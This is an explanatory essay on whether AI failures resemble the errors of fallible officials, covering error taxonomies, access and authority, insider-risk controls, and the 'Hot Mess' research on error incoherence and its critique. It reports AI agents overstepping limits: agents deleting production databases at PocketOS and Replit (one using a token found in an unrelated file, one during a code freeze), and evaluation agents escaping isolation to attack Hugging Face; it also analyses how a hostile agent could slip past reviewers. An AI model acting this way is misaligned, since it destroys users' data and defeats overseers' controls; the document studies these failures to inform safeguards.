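# AI error and human error: whether high-stakes AI failures are like the mistakes of fallible officials

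## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A common argument about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is compares its errors with those of the people whose work it is taking over. Societies already give fallible people the power to do great harm. A judge can send an innocent defendant to prison, and a military commander can order a strike on the wrong building. Either can do so without malice, by being tired, badly informed or not very good at the job. According to the argument, an incompetent AI system in the same role is therefore a familiar kind of danger.

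This comparison can be reassuring, because countries have long lived with bad judges and careless generals and have developed checks on them that might also work for machines. It can also be alarming, because if incompetence alone does this much damage, there is reason to worry even before machines become brilliant or malevolent.

### Three readings of the comparison

The claim runs together three ideas, and any one of them could be true while the others are false.

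On the first reading, AI errors are the same kind of thing as human errors. They have similar causes, take similar forms and can be reduced by similar precautions. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders reject this in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025). They point out that people have spent millennia building safeguards against common human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because people start to make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on a patient's limb before surgery so that the surgeon operates on the correct one. Each precaution fits a known human weakness, and might not catch the mistakes of a machine with different weaknesses. Their examples of odd machine behavior include a language model (a program trained on text to produce text) that would answer dangerous questions if the user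 drew the words as pictures made of keyboard symbols. Schneier and Sanders concede that people sometimes make baffling and inconsistent mistakes too, but say that this is rare and that employers tend to keep such people out of decision-making jobs.

The second reading compares how often machines fail with how often people fail. The errors need not be alike. A car that hits a pedestrian because its software misread a shadow counts the same as one that hits a pedestrian because the driver was texting. Engineers in nuclear power and similar industries already estimate the probability that a person will get a specific task wrong under specific conditions, a practice called human reliability assessment. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the methods, including the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. It also reports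 that good data are scarce and that the estimates still rely on expert judgement, so the human failure rates are less certain than they can look.

The third reading is about whether the public, the courts and employers should hold a machine to the same standard as a person. Someone could accept that a machine errs half as often as a human and still demand more of it. *Human error is ok machine madness is a no no why* (2026), a technology commentary on om.co, offers two possible reasons for such a demand, neither of which depends on the machine having a worse average error rate. The first is that a person's mistake usually stays local, while a model that has learned something wrong can repeat it everywhere. The second is that nobody yet has a record of AI failures to match the decades of documented accidents behind modern aviation safety.

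Arguments about AI often shift from one of these ideas to another. A self-driving car might make errors that no human driver would make, crash less often than human drivers, and still face a stricter legal test. We could not conclude from a low crash count that the ordinary driving exam suits it, or from a strange-looking crash that it is more dangerous than a taxi driver.

### Error, access and authority

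Xiao and colleagues report that "error" has no universal definition. The best-known one comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose work on accidents has greatly influenced risk management in aviation and other hazardous industries. His 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course reproduces, covers every occasion when a planned sequence of mental or physical activities fails to achieve its intended outcome, unless chance was to blame. Because chance can affect the outcome, the outcome alone does not show whether someone made an error. Reason gives two examples in *A Life in Error*, which Darby (2014) reviews in *Error Messages*. A pedestrian struck by falling space debris while crossing the street has not reached the other side, but has made no error. A golfer who slices the ball into a tree has played a bad shot, even if the ball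 bounces onto the green.

Reason's definition measures failure against the actor's own intention. This works for people, who can usually say what they were trying to do, but it is often unclear whether an AI system has an intention, or whether the one it reports is the one that drove its behaviour. An older definition, from the safety writer Petersen, measures failure from the outside, as a significant deviation from a required or expected standard of performance. Combining the two gives a definition that suits both people and machines. An error is an action or judgement that misses what the actor was meant to achieve, without intent to cause the resulting harm. "Meant" refers to the task as the people responsible for it understood it. Failures to act also count as errors, such as when a system does not send a needed warning.

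An official is a person who holds power over others by virtue of a post, such as a judge, a benefits officer or a military commander. That power has two parts, access and authority. Access is what a person or system can technically reach and change. Authority is what a person or system may decide, where other people then carry the decision out. The two are often separate. A records clerk may have access to every file in the building but no authority over any of them, and a judge can sentence someone to prison without having access to the cell.

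The distinction between access and authority also applies to machines. A program with the credentials to delete a company's database has access, regardless of what anyone intended it to do there. Popular Science's *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* reported in early 2015 that Maryland was using algorithms to determine which parolees needed closer supervision. Such an algorithm cannot visit or arrest anyone, but it has authority to the extent that officials act on its output.

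Intelligence, access and authority are different things. Adam Elkus's *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) uses the example of Vladimir Putin's planning for the invasion of Ukraine. Putin had a dictator's authority but depended on informants, spies and officers who reported whatever he wanted to hear. Elkus uses the case against stories in which a machine gets its way by cleverness alone, because a mastermind that cannot act directly needs other people to cooperate, and other people are unreliable. He grants that this does not decisively refute such stories, but the case illustrates the difference between how capable a decision-maker is and how much it can bring about.

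A base rate is how often a kind of failure happens per opportunity, such as per flight, mile or patient. It is easy to confuse with a share. The US road safety agency has attributed 94% of road crashes to driver error, a figure that Xiao and colleagues cite and that others have repeated as a fact about serious accidents in general. If drivers caused 94 out of 100 crashes, the share would be the same whether those crashes took place over a million miles or a billion, though drivers in the second case would crash a thousand times less often per mile. And where nearly every car has a human driver, nearly every driving error will be a human one. The figure doesn't show how a machine would do on the same roads.

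### Slips, mistakes and violations

Reason became interested in human error, as Darby retells it, after a mistake he made one afternoon in the early 1970s. He was making tea when a noisy Burmese cat demanded to be fed, and he opened a tin of cat food and spooned some into the teapot. There was nothing wrong with his plan for either task. Both tasks were habits that he carried out without much attention, and he performed a step from one while doing the other.

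In a slip, the plan is sound but the action does not follow it. Reason (2008) calls the failure a lapse when it is one of memory, such as forgetting a step. In a mistake, the action follows the plan but the plan is wrong. Reason gives medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake, even if the prescription is written as intended.

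A person commits a violation by knowingly breaking a rule, whether or not they intend harm. According to Reason's *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of the same book, violators typically mean to break the rule but not to cause the accident, though saboteurs and terrorists are exceptions. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, also divides human failure into unintentional errors and intentional violations. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* applies that scheme to chemical accidents in South Korea.

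A clerk who pays out housing benefit makes a slip if they mean to enter £500 but type £5,000 and submit it. They make a mistake if they enter the amount they intended but calculated it from last year's income limits. They commit a violation if they know a colleague must countersign large payments but pay without the signature, very likely out of kindness, because the queue is long and the colleague is at lunch.

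An AI agent could do the same work. Such an agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that receives a goal and carries out a series of steps towards it with tools such as email or a database. If the agent's written plan is to pay claimant 1432 but the command it issues pays claimant 1423, the error has the form of a slip. If it concludes that two records must belong to one person because they share a name and birth date, merges them as planned, and so stops payments to a real person, the error has the form of a mistake. A case would have the form of a violation if the agent's instructions required human approval for large payments, and the agent noted in its working that approval had not arrived but paid anyway because the task would otherwise remain unfinished.

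The labels are harder to apply to the agent than to the clerk. To tell a slip from a mistake, an observer must compare the action with the plan behind it, and can only guess if the agent writes no plan or writes one that does not govern what it does. Errors that look alike may also have different causes. Reason attributes slips to habit and wandering attention, and it is not obvious that a language model that transposes two digits has anything like either. The word "knowing" is the hardest to apply. A workable test for a machine is whether the rule was in its instructions and the agent could state the rule but still broke it. This test relies on conduct, so it leaves open what, if anything, the agent understood.

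Some kinds of failure are easier to notice than others. A payment of £5,000 is easy to spot as an error when the file shows £500. Reason argues that mistakes are harder to catch because it is not always clear what the right plan would have been, and people can keep disputing this even after the harm is discovered.

Violations often have more to do with the rules than with the person. Reason describes the shunters who coupled wagons for British Rail. The rule book forbade them to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing one set towards another. Sometimes, though, the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were compressed, which happened only at the moment of impact. The only immediate way to do the job was then to stand between the wagons as they met, and some shunters died there each year. According to Reason, rule books tend to gain a prohibition after each accident,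 so the range of permitted actions shrinks, while the range the job requires may not. An AI agent is in much the same position when it is ordered to finish a task and its prohibitions block every way of doing so, although the agent itself is not in danger.

All three kinds can occur in one event. Reason finds mistakes by the planners of the fatal 1986 experiment at the Chernobyl nuclear plant, which was meant to test a safety device. He also finds a serious slip by an operator who let the reactor's power fall too low, and then a series of deliberate departures from operating procedure by staff determined to complete the test. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, he remarks that the kind of slip that leads someone to switch on the kettle instead of the toaster may help to cause a catastrophe when it happens at a reactor's controls. Managers, journalists and lawyers nonetheless tend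 to assume that a terrible outcome must have been caused by an enormous blunder.

### "Too stupid" or too competent

The idea that AI might do great harm without ill will was widespread by 2015. People still repeat two remarks from that year, made within six months of each other, that express this idea but have nearly opposite implications.

Popular Science had already predicted that the AI that hurts people would be "very, very dumb". Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the magazine that the near-term risk came from autonomy, not intelligence. He imagined an algorithm that denied loans to many people because they used a mostly African-American social network, though nobody involved intended any racism. Compensation for victims usually depends on someone being at fault, and Calo worried that cases like this would have "victims without perpetrators".

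The better-known version came from Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the same university. On 30 April 2015, the department's news page quoted him as saying that the problem with machines was not that they were getting too smart but that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world" (University of Washington, *UW CSE's Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future*, 2015). The same words end a sentence on page 286 of *The Master Algorithm*, his popular book on machine learning from that year, as transcribed in *Master Algorithm* (iconix, 2017). Three pages earlier, Domingos puts the chance of a takeover by an AI equipped with the master algorithm at zero, unless people are foolish enough to program a computer to put itself above them.

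The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the line in a 2018 newspaper essay. In the reprinted version, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), she argues that the greatest danger is people trusting AI systems too much and giving them too much autonomy without fully knowing their limits. This shifts part of the fault from the machine to whoever appointed it. Some of her examples have aged, such as a phone that transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed", but her point about trust doesn't depend on them.

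Domingos is the most quoted source for the view that AI's danger is incompetence. In his 2018 Scientific American article, *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*, he judged AIs to be as flawed as people or more so, "just in different ways." For example, an AI might mistake a person crossing the street for a windblown plastic bag. His view is therefore hard to reconcile with the reading on which machine and human errors are the same kind of thing.

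The physicist Stephen Hawking made the other remark in October 2015, while answering public questions on Reddit. A teacher of AI had written that the software had no motives and wasn't evil, and that the real danger was the same as with any complex, half-understood code: it could behave unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that the media had misrepresented the worry about "evil AI", but he saw a different danger: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) gives the full text of his answer, and CNNMoney's *Stephen Hawking answers questions on Reddit AMA* (2015) carried the same words. Hawking wrote that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and that we would be in trouble if those goals differed from ours.

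In Hawking's illustration, the person in charge of a hydroelectric project, who is much like an official, has nothing against ants, but there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, and the ants drown. By Reason's definition the manager has made no error, since the plan was carried out and achieved its goal. The flooding looks like a failure only when it is judged by what the ants would have wanted. If the ants were instead humans who had commissioned the dam, the case would be an error in the broader sense, because the system would have achieved something other than what it was meant to achieve.

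The two remarks can both be true, because Domingos was describing computers already in use in 2015, while Hawking, answering another question in the same session, placed the danger in the distant future. But they call for different remedies, since making a system more capable is the natural fix for Domingos's problem and makes Hawking's worse. They also differ over who sets a machine's powers. Officials normally receive their powers from somebody else, and comparing a machine to an incompetent official assumes that the people who install it set its powers too. Hawking, following the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, expected an extremely intelligent system to seek more resources as a step towards whatever goal it had.

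## Whether danger comes from access and authority rather than malice

If the people who install an AI system decide what it can reach, they can cap the damage it does without first working out what it is aiming at. That is the attraction of the argument that danger comes from access and authority more than from ill will. It runs as follows:

- Nobody can cause harm without the means to cause it.
- Access and authority supply the means.
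- People and machines make errors without any ill will.
- Limiting access and authority therefore limits harm, whatever the motive.

An actor needs the means to do harm, but one that lacks them now may later get them without anyone's permission. A limit on access works only as long as the actor cannot get around it, and AI agents have already got around some. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

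The claim that access and authority supply the means to do harm is mostly right, but it leaves out skill and persuasion. A child at a bank teller's unlocked terminal has the teller's access and could damage the accounts, but would not know how to move money to a chosen account abroad. A criminal who tricks an employee into revealing a password starts with no access or authority and gains the employee's. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon, found that 16% of breaches began with phishing, the use of deceptive messages for this kind of trick. Limits on an actor therefore also have to cover the people that actor can influence.

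James Reason's example of putting cat food in a teapot shows that people make errors without ill will. How much of the world's harm such errors cause is a separate question that has to be answered with data.

The conclusion depends on what "limits harm" means. Taking away access lowers the worst outcome an actor can cause, but it might reduce expected harm by different amounts for a careless actor and a hostile one.

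### How much harm to expect

For errors, the harm to expect on average is the product of four quantities:

expected harm = number of actions × chance of error × chance that nobody catches the error × severity

Severity here means the average damage from an error that nobody catches. Access mainly affects severity, because a system cannot damage what it cannot reach. Authority mainly affects the chance of catching an error. If a system's decisions take effect without anyone's approval, nobody can stop a bad one.

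Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, derive a version of this formula for a single decision and apply it to a lender, using figures invented for illustration. An AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month and gets 3% of them wrong. A failure that takes effect costs the lender an average of $50,000 in fines, legal bills and lost reputation. About 85% of failures take effect when the process is almost fully automatic, compared with 15% when people review the larger approvals.

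| | Almost fully automatic | With human review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure | 3% | 3% |
| Chance that a failure takes effect | 85% | 15% |
| Average cost when it does | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss per decision | $1,275 | $225 |
| Harmful failures per month | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| Expected loss per month | $1,275,000 | $225,000 |

The software fails at the same rate in both columns. Review saves the lender $1,050,000 a month, far more than the $100,000 that Srivastava and Sah suppose it costs. To reach $225 per decision through better software alone, the lender would have to cut the failure rate from 3% to about 0.5%.

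Srivastava and Sah also argue that organizations tend to spend too much on improving models and too little on oversight, but the formula does not establish this. It multiplies its terms, so halving the failure rate has the same effect as halving the share of failures that get through. The better investment depends on what each costs, and the paper has no data on that.

Its main case study even suggests the opposite. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software that accidentally reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes before its staff could stop the trading. Srivastava and Sah estimate that tighter human control would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, and better testing before the launch to $45 million. Neither estimate is well supported. The first relies on a 98% chance of failure that the paper infers from the size of this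 one loss, but a single loss can't show that failure was so likely. The second assumes that better testing would have cut the chance of failure to 10%.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate stays the same however much the organization automates. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that this may not hold for Knight Capital, where heavy automation may itself have discouraged careful testing. Another assumption, that harm occurs only when the system fails, matters more for the argument about motive. A saboteur whose plan works has not failed, so the formula leaves out deliberate harm. It is therefore useful for thinking about errors, but it cannot show that motive is unimportant.

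### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software manages reservations, payments and vehicle records for car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Cursor* page, an AI agent deleted the company's live database. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. About 30 hours later, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

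The agent was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers can test changes safely. It found a mismatch in the login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting storage.

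The agent then sent a single command, which deleted the volume that held the live data. Railway's system ran the command without a confirmation prompt, and the deletion took nine seconds.

It also appeared to destroy the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. The next day was a Saturday, and people arrived to pick up cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the businesses reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

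Railway turned out to have another copy. In the company's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explained that Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of events such as fires and hardware failures, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. The deletion command had made the backups look unavailable. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the restoration took about an hour, but Crane had by then waited more than 30 hours to hear whether it was possible.

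Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made on its website, but not deletions made by programs that sent commands directly. The company has now extended the grace period to those deletions too. Tom's Hardware read Railway's reply as an admission of some of the blame.

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token gave complete control and that customers had asked for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, including some that worked only for one project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both could be partly right, because Crane wanted a token that could only change domains, while the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a program can act but not what it can do there. Even so, a token limited to the staging environment should have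 kept the agent away from the live data.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, this was a mistake in Reason's sense, a plan built on a false belief. It also looks like a violation, because the agent's instructions told it not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and it could quote the rule. But the rule as quoted covers commands for git, a program that tracks changes to code, and this command went to Railway. A model's explanation, written afterwards on request, is also weak evidence of what led to the action.

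Whatever produced the command, nobody had given the agent authority to delete anything, but it had access because it could reach a working token. Railway's system accepted the token as sufficient proof of authority and, as Abdelwahab says, treated the request like any other with valid credentials.

An employee with the same token could therefore have done the same damage just as fast. Abdelwahab thinks an employee would have been less likely to do it. He argues that people know why they are running a command, know that live data differs from test data, and stop to ask for help when they realize they have made a mistake. This is a somewhat generous view of people, and he offers no figures for it, but few employees would search unrelated files for a password to finish a routine job.

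A hostile employee could have done much worse. The token gave access to everything in the company's Railway account, so a saboteur could have waited for a holiday weekend, perhaps copied the customer records, and then deleted the rest of the account too. The access argument is most convincing for the off-site backups, which the token apparently couldn't reach and which would probably have survived sabotage just as they survived the error.

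Nine months earlier, in July 2025, there had been a similar deletion at Replit, a company whose AI agent builds software for people who may not be programmers. The agent deleted the live database of a user, the software investor Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that it wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin later recovered the data. This agent did not have to search for a password because it already had access to the live database. Tom's Hardware reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating customers' development databases from their live ones. In both cases written instructions had not stopped the agent, and the company responded by changing what an agent could access or what it could do irreversibly.

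### Treating models as insiders

Companies already guard against insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access will damage the organization, whether through carelessness or on purpose. Many of the precautions are the same for both. For example, a limit on how much money one employee can transfer will stop both a thief and someone who types an extra zero.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (10 October 2026) that companies treat AI models in the same way. His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes, and an outsider can take control of it. He does not claim that models are "necessarily malicious". He explicitly sets aside the problem of alignment, meaning how to give an AI system the right aims, and begins with containment.

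In the essay, Nadella mainly calls for the controls on what a model can access and do to sit outside the model. He traces this to a 1970s computer security principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. A token with narrower permissions would meet this standard, but the PocketOS agent's rule against destructive commands would not, because it was only text for the model to follow. Nadella also wants tamper-proof records of every meaningful action, checks that do not rely on the model to verify its own work, and a way for an authorized person to stop a model mid-task.

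Nadella repeated the idea in Sydney in November. Neely (2026) reported the speech in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* and added, by comparison, that a company does not let an analyst sign for payments from its treasury just because the analyst is brilliant. Neely complains that companies often use a single click to decide both how capable an AI system is and what it may do.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) attributes 53% of insider incidents to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders, and 20% to outsiders using stolen credentials. The study covers 7,490 incidents, and the institute interviewed 8,750 computer and security staff at 354 organizations. DTEX, which sells protection against insider risk, sponsored it.

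The average costs are more surprising than the shares because they differ by less than 1%, at $747,107 for a negligent incident and $742,125 for a malicious one. In *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, the institute's founder, Ponemon (2026), advises companies to deal with negligence first because it is behind most incidents. If malice made no difference to the damage, this advice would be sensible and the access argument would look very strong.

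The figures do not show that. The costs are mostly company spending on responses such as monitoring, investigation and containment, and an average can hide a few very large disasters. "Negligent" in this study also includes employees who ignore security policies, so some of these incidents are violations, though not malicious ones. And the 53% is a share of incidents, which has the same weakness as the claim that drivers cause 94% of crashes. Nearly all employees are careless at times and few are hostile. Suppose that one employee in 100 is hostile. That employee would cause 27% of the incidents and the other 99 together would cause 53%, so each hostile employee would cause about 50 times as many incidents as an ordinary colleague.

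Verizon's report draws on a much wider group of sources, with nearly 100 contributors that include police forces, insurers and firms that investigate break-ins. It covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches and attributes 8% to miscellaneous errors and 3% to misuse of privileges, so errors again far outnumber misuse. Misuse is not always malicious, since it includes cases such as an employee emailing company files to a personal account to work from home. But Verizon warns that when an employee acts maliciously, the damage can occasionally match or exceed that of an outside attack, especially if the employee has privileged access. The report gives no figure for how often this happens.

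There is decent evidence that insiders do harm by error more often than by malice, but only poor evidence that the two are equally dangerous given the same access.

### Random errors and deliberate harm

Some simple arithmetic suggests that they are not equally dangerous at all. Imagine an agent that can choose among a million possible actions at every step, ten of which would be catastrophic. It makes an error on 1% of its steps, and when it does, it picks an action at random. The chance of a catastrophe on any one step is then

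0.01 × 10/1,000,000 = 1 in 10 million.

If an agent with the same access were seeking a catastrophe and knew which ten actions would cause one, it would take one of them on its first step, making the danger per step ten million times greater.

The two agents also respond differently to safeguards. If the operator blocks nine of the ten catastrophic actions, the risk from random error drops to 1 in 100 million, but the hostile agent uses the remaining action. The two are equally safe only when the operator blocks all ten.

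Review has the same weakness. If a reviewer catches 85% of bad actions, as in the lending example, accidents fall by 85%. But a hostile agent that can keep trying has about an 80% chance of getting at least one bad action past the reviewer in ten attempts, assuming that each attempt is independent and nobody shuts the agent down after catching the first. It could improve its odds by disguising the action or waiting until the reviewer is busy. Partial limits and imperfect checks, which are most of the safeguards organizations have, therefore protect much better against error than against malice. This is one reason some organizations require two people to approve their most dangerous actions.

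A 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe per action is small only if the agent takes few actions. Over a billion actions, it gives an average of 100 catastrophes, even without malice. A clerk who took one action a minute for a 40-year career would take between four and five million actions and, at the same error rate, have a little over a one-in-three chance of causing at least one catastrophe. Reaching a billion actions would take more than 200 such careers, but software can get there far faster. Limiting how many actions a system may take therefore protects against error, though it does almost nothing to stop an agent that intends harm and needs only one action to cause it.

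The figure of 100 assumes that nobody fixes anything after the first disaster. Railway changed its deletion rules within days of the PocketOS incident, so a real series of accidents might stop well short of 100. It might also end with the first accident, if that one is bad enough.

A bigger problem with the arithmetic is that real errors are not random. Nobody could delete a storage volume by hitting keys at random. The PocketOS agent competently found a token, identified a volume and wrote a working command, all to remove an obstacle. As far as anyone can tell, it meant no harm, but pursuing a goal led it to a catastrophic action far more directly than chance would have. If errors of this kind hit catastrophic actions a thousand times as often as random ones do, the chance rises to 1 in 10,000 per action, and a billion actions give 100,000 catastrophes. The multiplier of a thousand is only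 an illustration, but any realistic estimate would have to include one. Many kinds of actors fall between the bumbling clerk and the saboteur, pursuing a harmless goal by a destructive route.

Access and authority determine how much harm an actor can do, as long as it cannot acquire more of either. Motive determines how likely it is to do that much. If an operator can restrict a system's access and authority enough to rule out terrible harm, it doesn't need to know what the system is aiming at, which is why Nadella could reasonably start with containment. But an agent that maintains databases has to be able to change them, and a system that makes important decisions can make bad ones. Such systems can still do serious harm, so a great deal depends on what they are trying to do.

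## Whether AI failures are mistakes or wrong aims

Training or a calculator could help an official who keeps miscalculating housing benefit. But an official who calculates perfectly and is trying to pay out as little as possible would do more damage with better tools. The comparison between AI errors and human errors is most useful if AI systems resemble the first official. If they resemble the second, their failures are not mistakes, and making them more skilful won't help.

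In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They did the research through a fellowship program at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They use "hot mess" to mean a person or machine whose behavior does not consistently serve any goal.

### Measuring inconsistency

Their method is to give a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and see whether its failures agree with one another. A model that is after the wrong thing should keep going wrong in the same way, while a hot mess should go wrong differently each time. Statisticians have a standard way to separate the two:

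error = bias² + variance

Error here is the average squared distance between the model's answers and the correct one. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. Error incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

error incoherence = variance / error

It runs from 0, where every attempt goes wrong in the same way, to 1, where the errors have no common direction. Suppose the correct answer is 0:

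| The model's answers | Average answer | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 or −1, equally often | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 three times in four, otherwise −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Every answer in the table is off by exactly 1, so the error is the same in each row. The model that always answers 1 seems to be aiming at the wrong number. The model that in effect tosses a coin is also wrong every time, but its errors average out to zero. When the coin favors +1, a quarter of the error is consistent and the rest is random variation.

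Multiple-choice answers are not numbers, so Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula based on the probability a model gives each option. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic checks each attempt passed.

### What the tests found

In summer 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which are now well behind the best. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers also trained small models on an artificial problem: moving step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface.

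Their most robust finding is that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer or take more actions. To check whether this was because harder questions take longer, the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. On the bowl problem, larger models learned the location of the bottom faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

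Most models made slightly more consistent errors when given a larger reasoning budget. This effect was much smaller than the increase in inconsistency when a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question.

Combining several answers also helped, as the formula predicts. Averaging three answers from the model in the last row of the table reduces the variance from 0.75 to 0.25 and leaves bias² at 0.25, so the error halves and error incoherence drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But averaging works better for questions than for actions, because an irreversible action, such as deleting a database, can't be repeated and averaged.

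In a summary of their work, Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of goals nobody trained into the system. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. They expect such failures partly because important work tends to involve long chains of actions, where small deviations add up unless something corrects them. They also argue that language models have to be trained to pursue goals, and that keeping such a complicated system on one course is hard.

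If they are right, the bungling official is a reasonable comparison, though a meltdown is still a meltdown.

### What the measure misses

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, sharply criticized the conclusion and objected above all to the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent has no stable purpose, but the formula measures only whether a model's errors agree from one attempt to the next. A burglar who tries a different window every night has a stable purpose, yet he would look incoherent to someone who recorded only which window he broke.

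The critic also pointed out that the measure ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost perfectly incoherent, but this does not show that its aims are harmless. A broken program that prints the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent.

Tasks with only two outcomes show the problem most clearly. Count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and let p be the probability of success. The error is then 1 − p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), so

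error incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

On a single pass-or-fail check, error incoherence equals the success rate, so rare failures will tend to look incoherent whatever causes them. An agent that deliberately sabotages one job in 100 gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent that fails one job in 100 through bad luck. The software tests in *The Hot Mess of AI* combine many such checks, so they have this weakness too.

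Another limit is that nobody can calculate bias without knowing the correct answer, and an instruction like "run this department well" doesn't have one the way a quiz question does. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this restricts what they can conclude about open-ended and hidden goals. The critic went further and accused them of assuming away deceptive models, which behave well until they have a chance to do otherwise. One of the researchers replied that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. That is true once the model acts on its plan, but a test can't measure this bias while the model is still behaving well.

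The two sides also disagreed about model size. The critic said that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were more consistent or about the same. The researcher replied that in two of the three settings in the paper's main comparison, more intelligence went with more incoherence. But one of those two is the bowl problem, and the other is a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, famous humans and organizations by intelligence and coherence. Only the third setting tested existing language models, and its result was mixed. The critic has the stronger argument here. Also, when small models miss the bottom of a bowl because they are not good enough to find it, we learn little about wrong aims.

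The researchers agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated what their results imply for superintelligent systems. One of them apologized for parts of the online summary, which they had written more hastily than the paper. They revised both texts to use "error incoherence" and to distinguish the makeup of errors from their frequency. The summary now describes the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent. They stood by their claim about the effect of task length. They also maintained that a highly incoherent model would be safer, because any harmful goal it pursued would change from one run to the next.

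Even where errors really are inconsistent, they may have different causes, which the measure does not distinguish. In a long task, an agent might read a warning at the start and lose track of it thousands of words later, which resembles what James Reason calls a lapse. Or it might never look for the fact that would have revealed the danger. The PocketOS agent may be an example, since by its own account it guessed that its deletion would affect only the test environment. Or an agent might have every relevant fact in view and do the harmful thing anyway.

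One proposed way to separate mistakes from wrong aims is to replay each failure with changes. If repeating the warning just before the decision fixes the behavior, the agent had lost track of the warning. If the agent behaves well once it has an easy way to ask for more information, it had failed to check. Failures that persist after both changes are the most likely to come from a wrong aim. This test would be more useful than counting how often wrong answers agree, because it would also show developers what to fix.

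### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test of the accident view, because the agents worked for days and left long records of their reasoning. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills by having each agent exploit a specified flaw in a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that was not part of their assigned tasks.

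According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study what the agents had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

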